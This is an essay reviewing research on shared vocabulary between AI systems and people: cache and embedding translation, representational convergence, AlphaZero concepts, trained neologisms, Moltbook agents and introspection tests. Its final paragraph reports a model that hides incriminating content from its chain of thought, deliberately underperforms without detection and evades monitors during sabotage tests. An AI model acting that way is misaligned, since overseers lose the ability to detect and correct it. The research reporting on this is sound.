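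Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, had more success. They first trained a translator to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have produced from the same text, then trained it further on whether the receiver answered correctly. In the hardest condition, the receiver was given neither the text nor the question. The translated cache beat both written messages and an earlier translator in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. A receiver can hardly guess the answer to a mathematics problem it wasn't given, so the cache must have carried some of the problem's content. Chen and colleagues also transferred caches from a Mistral model to a Qwen model.

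Their translator learned from texts that both models had processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. Its method, vec2vec, trains networks to map the vectors of two models into a common space and out again. A second set of networks is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and training continues until they can no longer do so reliably. Training also penalises changes to a vector when it is translated into the other model's space and back, and changes to the distances between passages.

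On new texts similar to the training data, the translated vector was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100% of cases. For six of the 20 model combinations, however, the vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. The method would be least reliable on hospital data. On patient records, the success rate for translating from the model GTR to the model E5 fell from 84% to 1%, and several other combinations got less than 15%.

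In all these exchanges, people lose the ability to read the messages. If the first robot sends "the floor in B is wet", the supervisor can check the floor, correct the message or find it in the log after an accident, but she can do none of this if it sends 4,000 numbers. Ramesh and Li acknowledge this loss and suggest translating activations by the beliefs they produce in the receiving agent. For example, an engineer could send the same vector to the second robot in many corridors and observe when it slows down. Her translation would be a hypothesis about the message, and she would have to test it like any other label.

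Vectors that people can't read can still expose private information. Jha and colleagues extracted sensitive details about documents from their vectors alone, without access to the model that produced them.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if some learned from images and others from text. Such convergence would make translation between networks easier. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. The success of vec2vec on familiar text also supports the hypothesis, because the method has to match two models' embedding spaces using only the shapes of those spaces.

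Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more chance correlations in a limited sample of inputs. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. Increasing the depth of both networks from 12 layers to 48 raises the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304.

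To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that its vector for a frog might be paired with the other's vector for a ship. They recomputed the scores many times and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence of overall structure largely disappeared. What remained was agreement about neighbours, meaning which inputs lie closest to a given input. If each network lists the k nearest neighbours of every input, the lists of two unrelated networks overlap by

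k / (n − 1)

on average, where n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%. Real networks overlapped significantly more than chance, but they didn't agree on how far away the neighbours were.

This result is also disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the scores Gröger and colleagues compared differ in both scale and what they measure, so the contrast between local and overall similarity is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, and leaves the question open.

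*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) presents evidence against a strong reading of the hypothesis. In language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, similarity was higher before training (0.864) than after it (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. The similarity score grows with network width, so part of both figures may be due to chance. But if the finding holds, two robots might represent a wet floor similarly but represent what to do about it differently.

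If both robots' networks place the same frames near each other, the hospital's engineer would need far fewer examples for the second robot than if she started again. After labelling 50 frames for the first robot, she could show the same frames to the second and expect nearby frames to deserve the same labels. However, most of the evidence for such agreement comes from models trained on large collections of text and images, not from agents that learned by trial and error.

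Even if the robots' networks converged completely, that wouldn't determine what a word covers. Both networks could place damp floors at exactly the same distances between wet and dry ones, and "wet" might or might not include damp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related point that alignment between models doesn't establish what their representations are about. People draw the line according to what they need the word for, and a cleaner may draw it differently from a nurse pushing a bed. A word such as "slippery" may even apply to floors that are far apart in both networks.

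## What can be done when a learned concept has no human word?

The delivery robot may brake because of a mixture of glare, corridor width and distance from the last turn, and nobody in the hospital has a word for that mixture. The supervisor could learn the concept from examples without naming it, or someone could coin a new word (a neologism) for it.

In 2022 Been Kim, first author of the TCAV work, drew this situation as two overlapping sets, with H containing what people represent and M what a machine represents. The overlap, M ∩ H, might include "wet floor". H − M contains what only people represent, such as the babies asleep in the maternity ward, and M − H contains what only the machine represents, such as the robot's mixture. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) criticize most interpretability research for trying to fit M into the overlap,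 and they search M − H instead. The board game Go provides a well-known hint that M − H is not empty. In 2016 the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised him and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

The overlap between human and machine concepts may also be smaller than it looks. In the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that most concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection.

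### Finding new chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any person. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. A search program uses these numbers to explore many lines of play and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains why AlphaZero chooses one line over another, and that this concept is a direction in the network's activation space.

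They first collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger than the other, so these positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late. For each position, write zₜ⁺ for the activations at step t of the line that AlphaZero chose, and zₜ⁻ for the activations at the same step of a rejected line. The method then solves

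minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. A concept should contain nothing irrelevant, and keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero. In practice, the inequality needs a positive margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

Suppose the layer had only two units and the margin were 1. The chosen line exceeds the rejected one by (1, 0.5) at the first step and by (2, −1) at the second. The vectors (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) both satisfy the two constraints, but the method picks (1, 0) because its sum is 1 rather than 1.2. That choice gives zero weight to the second unit, whose difference is positive at the first step and negative at the second.

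Some plans are meant to prevent something, such as losing a piece, and for those the method reverses the inequality. Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with several rejected lines that branch off at different depths, to exclude vectors that fit one pair by accident. Such fits are likely because the layer they mainly used has 16,384 activations and a single position supplies few constraints.

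The researchers checked the method on concepts that chess players already have. For strategic themes, the inequality held in 92% of the cases not used in the search. For the concepts built into Stockfish, another chess engine, it held in 76%. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations toward the vector for a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, at least for the better vectors. AlphaZero's moves therefore depend on some of these vectors.

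### Filtering for what is teachable and new

Most of the vectors the search finds are useless because they describe either a single position or a concept people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that best exemplify the concept. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions, then tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they report, the student improved much more after training on the concept's positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

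The second filter asks whether the concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from strong human games through the network. They extracted the main directions in each set of activations and tried to rebuild the concept vector from them:

novelty(v) = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

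If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

The novelty score measures what people play rather than what they know. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Similarly, the teachability filter doesn't measure whether people can learn a concept, because its student is a network that shares AlphaZero's architecture and early training.

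### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

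The numbers of puzzles in the last column are inferred from the paper's percentages, which fit 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth.

| Player | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 0 to 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 | 4 to 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 | 3 to 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 6 to 7 of 16 |

The players' combined correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each player were equally likely to get better or worse. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so an easier set in the last phase could explain part of the result.

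The study also lacks a control group. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster may have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play without learning a concept. To tell the two apart, the study needed a group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, as the student network did in the comparison runs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conclude from the study that the concepts were alien but learnable, which is too strong given that half of the players solved only one or two extra puzzles.

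The players' comments add some support. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen at once. The pawn move weakened the opposing king's shelter, and in one line this made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Players have long provoked such pawn moves, so any new element is the connection with the later sacrifice. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever. On this concept, the same player solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

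Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle, because the opponent seemed able to hold on to the extra material. Some players wrote down AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. The score may therefore underestimate what they understood.

A later version of the paper appeared in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The concepts never received names. Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid needing a new language, and they described each concept only by its links to existing ones such as "space" and "recapture". A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts can use it in play but needs the puzzles to teach it to a colleague.

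### Training a new word

A name would let people refer to a concept without the puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues argue in the position paper that words survive when they are general enough to reuse and specific enough to inform, as "doomscroll" is. They add that a new word helps people avoid wishful labels. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. A label such as "sentiment-M" would have reminded everyone that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one. The hospital's engineer would have the same reason to prefer "C17" to "slippery".

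*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add words for such concepts to a language model. A language model has a table that stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment it can take as input. The method adds one entry to this table for the new word and trains only that entry, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

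The training examples define the word. Each consists of a request x that ends with "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the new word, a chosen answer y⁺ that shows the concept, and a rejected answer y⁻ that doesn't. Training searches for the embedding e that minimises the average loss L over all examples:

minimise over e: average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss compares the model with its state before training. Write Δ(y) for the change in the log-probability of an answer y. Then

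L = −log s(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]) − log s(βΔ(y⁺))

where s is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the changes count. The first term falls when the chosen answer gains more than the rejected one. This could also happen if both became less likely and the rejected answer fell faster, so the second term requires the chosen answer to become more likely in absolute terms. With β at 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39. If the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 1, it drops to 0.95.

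Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, with 2,100 examples each. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. An average of 22 sentences would close half of this gap, and the new word closed 98% of it.

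| Concept | New word (%) | Long description (%) | Best synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words worked very well for every concept except long answers. A value above 100% means that the model overshot the examples, which raises the averages. Capping every value at 100% would lower the first two averages to about 90% and 78%.

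The choice of loss also mattered, since training the model only to raise the probability of the chosen answers closed 70% of the gap. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word closed only 46% in Gemma, on five of the concepts. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86% this way. A capable model can evidently learn most of such a concept from a few examples, without any change to its vocabulary.

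### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what each new word meant, although the training examples never describe the concept. They call this self-verbalization. For the wrong-answer word, Gemma's output described incomplete and incoherent answers and compared them to "a digital shrug".

A description may be made up, even if it is fluent, so the researchers tested each one by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured the model's behaviour again. If "Give me a ~c answer" produces short answers, and still does with the description in place of ~c, the description has captured something that affects the model.

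The long descriptions in the table closed 83% of the gap on average. To produce them, Gemma answered a twelve-item questionnaire, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini could have drawn partly on the style of Gemma's answers. When the new word makes Gemma repeat "like", its questionnaire answers are also full of "like", which any reader could notice. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini used this pattern to describe that concept.

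Plug-in evaluation also measures only a description's effect. The instruction for the wrong-answer word was to give random words, misspellings and truncated replies, but the training examples were answers with factual errors. The instruction still scored 127%, because random words are also wrong answers. A description, like a surrogate model, can pass the test by producing the right score for a different reason.

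Single-word synonyms did worse, and some seem to come from the word whose embedding was the starting point. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single" and produced "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

### The case of "lack"

The best-known synonym came from an informal experiment. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and one of them was "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu, for example, listed the main ingredients in one-word sentences and added "Repeat." The same request also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never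 been exposed to the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to people but affects models similarly. An odd word alone doesn't produce the effect, since "Give me a record answer" left Gemma's answers at 42.8 sentences. But the claim that people would not understand "lack" rests on the researchers' impression. Someone asked for a "lack answer" might well guess to leave things out. Both models also come from Google, so they may have learned the association from similar data.

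The full reply containing "lack" falsely described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and derived the synonyms from this etymology. One of those synonyms worked anyway. Gemma's account of the word was therefore useful as a source of guesses to test, but not as a report of what training had done.

### Other models and other kinds of words

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the experiment with two words in Mistral 7B, a model from a different company. "~short" closed 95.5% of the gap to short answers, and "~kidmode" closed 69.2% of the gap to answers suited to schoolchildren. Each word consists of 4,096 trained numbers. They compared the words with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains 3.4 million numbers. LoRA did worse, but the fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself,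 and they had not searched for LoRA's best settings.

Plain English was a stronger baseline. When Park and colleagues put the instruction that had generated the training examples in the prompt, it closed 94.8% and 85.7% of the two gaps. A new word therefore had no clear advantage for a concept that people could already describe.

The two words also combined badly: when both were in the prompt, the answers closed only 23.4% of the gap for "~kidmode". Hewitt and colleagues had similar trouble with pairs of words at first, but training with more varied request sentences raised the average score for pairs from 52% to 76%. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained new tokens specifically to combine. Each token stood for a procedure, such as an operation on a string of digits, and every training example mixed that procedure with others the model already knew. The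 tokens then worked with procedures that had not occurred in training, and tokens trained separately worked together without further training. Park's poor result may therefore come from how the words were taught.

A model may follow requests that use a new word but still fail to answer questions about the concept it names. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report pilot runs on small Qwen models in which they trained words only through commands like "Give me a ~c answer". In 11 of 12 cases, the models then failed tests of whether they could recognise the concept in a text and compare two texts for it. When training also included questions such as "Does this contain ~c?", the models passed in almost every run.

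Africa and Holmes used question training to teach larger models a word for reckless advice about extreme sports. The models could then tell reckless answers from safe ones almost perfectly, but they described the word poorly. When asked for a one-word meaning or synonym, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and gave "risky" and "careless" only a few times. Gemma most often answered "understand". OLMo, a third model, produced words like "object" and "entity", which reflect the starting word "thing". A bad self-description therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing.

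### Are new words needed?

One could argue that existing vocabulary is enough, because people often extend their knowledge with a longer description instead of a new word, and no one can understand a concept that can't be described. Hewitt and colleagues grant in the position paper that some description probably exists for any concept, but they consider it too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

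That makes convenience the main argument for new words, and most of the experiments don't support a stronger one. The researchers created the seven concepts in Gemma with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so all seven lay in the overlap from the start. The experiments show that a model can learn a new word, but not that people lacked a word for the concept.

Two of the trained words come closer to M − H. For one, Hewitt and colleagues chose answers that were more probable under the larger Gemini model than a reference answer. English can describe this property, but a person can't easily recognise it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples.

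The other word, from the position paper, stands for answers that Gemma itself scores highly. Asking for an "extremely good" answer in this sense led to an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". In response to the second request, the model refused to give a tiramisu recipe, saying it might be unsafe. People learned from this that refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest.

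Berthon and colleagues add another reason why a word can work better than its definition. They gave several language models three examples of an operation on strings of bits. For XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding a description of the rule. For its opposite, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in print as "XNOR", so the models had probably learned to link it to the procedure by seeing it used many times. Hewitt and colleagues created this kind of link deliberately when they trained new words.

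A second objection is that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since today's models already share far more with people than earlier ones did. The position paper replies that machines that surpass people will widen the gap. AlphaZero is consistent with this, because it became strong without human games and gives less weight to material than most players do. Language models, however, learn from human writing and may well keep moving closer to people. Evidence that networks are becoming more like one another wouldn't show that they are becoming more like people, because two networks can share a concept that no person has.

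Others would rather map the whole mechanism, including every feature and connection, than coin words for parts of its behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map is feasible for large models or would be enough to understand them. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the small worm *C. elegans* but still don't understand the worm in any useful sense. A description also has to leave out detail to be usable, which is why nobody would explain a network atom by atom.

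However, the defenders of a map are right that neologism learning doesn't reveal which activations produced the model's answers. It only ties a word to the difference between chosen and rejected answers. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it leaves the problem of faithfulness unsolved, and they judge a word by whether it helps people and machines communicate something useful. The method also can't discover a concept, because someone has to supply the examples that define it. The search for concepts in AlphaZero can discover them, but it doesn't name them. A researcher could combine the two methods by using the positions that exemplify a discovered concept as training examples for a new word.

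### Whether a word for the model alone is shared

Gemma and Gemini share the word "lack" to some extent, since asking for a "lack answer" affects both in much the same way. A person who has read about the experiment can type the word to get a short answer, but someone could get the same result by pressing an unlabelled button after noticing what it does. The person typing "lack" shares the word only if she can also predict which new answers the model would count as "lack" answers.

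To test this, researchers could show people some examples of a learned word, have the people and the model sort a hundred new texts, and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Africa and Holmes did the model's half of this when they tested recognition. The studies of new words left out the human half because they relied on programs and language-model judges to score the results. In the chess study, people faced new cases but had no word for the concept.

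In the hospital example, the engineer could invent the word "blick" for the robot's mixture of glare, width and distance. She would show the supervisor twenty frames in which the pattern is active and twenty similar ones in which it isn't, then test her on a hundred new frames. If the supervisor's answers matched the robot's with a kappa of 0.8, she could tell the night staff to keep the blood samples out of blick corridors, and they would soon learn the word from her. A kappa near zero would mean that the examples hadn't taught her the concept, so "blick" would be no more useful to her than the label C17.

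## Do language models already provide the shared vocabulary?

Before coining "blick" and teaching it from photographs, the engineer might ask whether a language model could save her the work. Language models take instructions, give reasons and exchange messages in ordinary English. Nobody had to write them an ontology or have them settle on words through games. They can also combine words freely, as in "slippery ramp".

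Software agents and people already share a language on Moltbook, a website launched in January 2026. It copies the discussion site Reddit, except that agents built on language models write the posts. A user sets up an agent mostly by describing its personality and interests in plain words, and the agent then reads, posts and replies on a schedule. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, counted 5,042 agents in five Moltbook communities over two weeks. Although the agents ran on different models with different instructions, they wrote 73,899 posts and comments in a language that people can read.

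We need separate evidence that a language model uses words as people do and that its reports about its own computation are true. The strongest case that language models already provide the shared vocabulary is that they learned their words from an enormous number of human uses. A model should therefore use words as people do, and a supervisor who asks it for a reason gets one in words she knows. But the model might use "wet" exactly as the nurses do and still give "the floor was wet" as its reason when wetness did not affect its output. It might also report its computation correctly in words that it uses differently from her.

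### The same words on Moltbook and Reddit

Goyal and colleagues compared the Moltbook texts with 189,838 posts and comments from Reddit communities on the same five topics. For each topic they chose 15 words, such as "grief" and "anxiety" for offmychest, where people unburden themselves. A text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a vector, gave each use of a word a position that depended on its context. The researchers then averaged the positions on each platform and measured how far apart the two averages were:

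distance = 1 − cos(m, r)

Here m is the average for Moltbook, r is the average for Reddit, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Uses also vary within a platform, so the researchers divided the distance by how far a use typically is from its own platform's average.

| Community | Distance | Distance divided by average spread | Spread on Reddit | Spread on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
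| Offmychest | 0.345 | 0.719 | 0.516 | 0.443 |
| Philosophy | 0.236 | 0.539 | 0.396 | 0.479 |
| Technology | 0.169 | 0.328 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Consciousness | 0.077 | 0.182 | 0.406 | 0.438 |
| Trading | 0.076 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.464 |

The gap was more than four times as large for the emotional words as for the trading words, and agents used the emotional words more uniformly than people did. The small gap for consciousness seems odd, since it is doubtful that the agents are conscious. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained a lot of philosophy of mind, which the agents reproduce closely.

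I hesitate to call these distances differences in meaning. A person might write that her grief hasn't lifted since her mother died, while an agent writes that grief is a process of integration. The encoder would place these two uses of "grief" apart even if both writers agreed about who is grieving. Style differed a lot between the platforms. "I" was 72% rarer in the agents' posts, and a classifier identified a text's platform 95.2% of the time. Some of the difference may also come from the agents' owners, because the researchers couldn't separate autonomous agents from those that people steered closely. Very active agents, one of which wrote 4,219 texts, don't explain the whole difference. When the researchers capped each author's contribution, the gap in offmychest shrank but was still the largest.

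### How far apart people are

People also differ from one another, so a gap between people and models means little without a human baseline. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, propose a way to measure one. They had 125 people define nine concepts in their own words, by completing sentences such as "A plant is...". An encoder turned each definition into a vector. For every pair of people i and j, the researchers computed a distance d between 0 and 1 and split it into parts:

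dᵢⱼ = α + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

α is the average distance for the concept, aᵢ and aⱼ are how much further than average persons i and j are from everyone else, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. Sharedness is 1 − α. Idiosyncrasy is the share of the variation in distances that comes from aᵢ and aⱼ.

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". These values are less impressive than they look because definitions of different things would also score fairly high by the same calculation. One person's definition of a rose and another's definition of a jacket would score about 0.67. Definitions of a rose and a flower would score about 0.80, slightly more than two people's definitions of a plant. Idiosyncrasy was between 65% and 73%, so much of the disagreement came from particular people whose definitions were far from everyone else's.

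Durstewitz and Buehler also checked whether a person's definition of a word predicts how they use it. Participants saw two descriptions, such as a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot, and chose the one closer to their idea of a plant. They chose the description nearer to their own definition 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another participant's definition predicted their choice nearly as well, at 60.6%. The measure therefore picks up real differences in meaning, but only a little of what is specific to each person.

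The study compared people only with people, and its numbers aren't on the same scale as those from Moltbook. A researcher could add a language model as the 126th participant and check whether the model's personal term falls within the human range. That would still test definitions, and the encoder that measures them is itself a model trained on text.

### Word ratings and shared brain responses

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) used brain activity as the standard. One speaker told eight stories in Mandarin while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from the speaker's brain, and 22 listeners later heard the recorded stories in the same kind of scanner. Separately, 20 people and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, motor action and emotion.

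From the ratings, the researchers estimated which part of the speaker's brain activity went with each dimension. They then used that part to predict the listeners' activity. The contribution of a dimension is

R²(with the dimension) − R²(without it)

where R² is the share of variation in the listeners' activity that the prediction explains. Both versions include the sound of the speech, so the difference isn't just due to everyone hearing the same noises.

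When all ten dimensions were combined, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as the human ratings did, and both did better than random ratings. But the dimensions contributed in different patterns for human and model ratings, and a classifier that used both the brain regions and the timing could tell the human pattern from every model's. The largest differences involved emotion, socialness and animacy (how alive a thing seems). More capable models were generally closer to people, but the overlap on emotion didn't improve.

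Hong and colleagues conclude that equal prediction doesn't prove equal meaning. But they tested the numerical ratings models gave to isolated words, not the models' activations or their use of the words in sentences. GPT-4.1, the most capable of the five models tested, is also well behind the models in use by late 2026.

The two studies used very different methods, but both found the weakest match on emotional words. In the hospital, I would worry less about the word "wet" than about "distressed" in an instruction to keep away from distressed patients. But neither study had people and models sort the same new cases, so neither gives the kappa that the supervisor would want for either word.

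Conversation could bring a person and an agent closer to a shared meaning, but perhaps because the person adapts to the agent. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) had 36 people work out the meaning of words with conversational agents. In one task, participants planned a good last day in San Francisco for a friend. The agent first linked "good" to "thrilling", then mentioned that the friend loved baking and that a local bakery offered a class. Participants changed their definitions in response to such suggestions. In the first of the two studies, which had 20 participants, the researchers scripted the agent's side in advance, so only the person could adapt.

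### What a model can put into words

Even with perfect agreement about "wet", the supervisor wouldn't know whether a model's explanation is true. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations behind a model's reports. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at that point or later.

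To find these directions at layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation vector at that layer and h_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The fraction describes how a small change in the first affects the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects that occur in only one context. Multiplying J by h_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual procedure for scoring its next word, gives a list of the words that the activations favour.

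Some of these words are steps in a calculation that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time across 50 similar questions.

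Only a small part of a concept can be reported this way. The researchers built ordinary concept vectors and split each into a combination of up to 16 word directions and a remainder. The word directions typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

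The most important experiment for the hospital used a passage in Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations and asked which language the passage was in. The model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so the model used one representation of the passage's language to answer questions about it and another to continue the text.

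A robot run by such a model could show the same split. If its braking were as automatic as continuing a Spanish text, an engineer could change its answer from "the floor is wet" to "the floor is dry" without changing its speed. Even if the original answer was accurate, it wouldn't have helped cause the braking.

Anthropic summarises a broader test in which Claude still conversed normally without the word directions but lost its more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens, in its basic form, only finds concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary has an entry for "wet" but none for the robot's mixture of glare, width and distance.

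### Noticing a concept without naming it

Researchers can also test a model's reports by planting something for it to find. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did this with two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, added a concept vector v to its activations,

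h′ = h + αv

and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The number α sets the strength of the injection. They repeated this for 821 concepts at many layers.

Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1 to 14%. Llama's figures were 4 to 32% and 1 to 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

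Lederman and Mahowald conclude from the wrong answers that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fill in a common, concrete word. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it. Even the correct answers are weak evidence of introspection, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen named the concept much less often.

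The "yes" answers also call for caution. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it also said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald found more "yes" answers to the real question than to these controls at the layer used in that setting, so they think Qwen can still detect injections to some extent.

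Gurnee and colleagues got better results with Claude, which named the injected concept in most trials. But they injected the word directions themselves, which by definition lead the model to say the word. This may explain why the two results differ. An ordinary concept vector lies mostly outside those directions, so injecting one could noticeably disturb the network without leading the model to name the concept.

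### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This has an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because the model reads the text as it continues and the text can influence the answer. But it may not give the supervisor a full explanation, since the spider example shows that a model can take a step without writing it down. The lens also detected words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a safety test of Claude. Removing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model hadn't shown before.

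People who supervise AI systems may not need a complete account, as long as the text reveals misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

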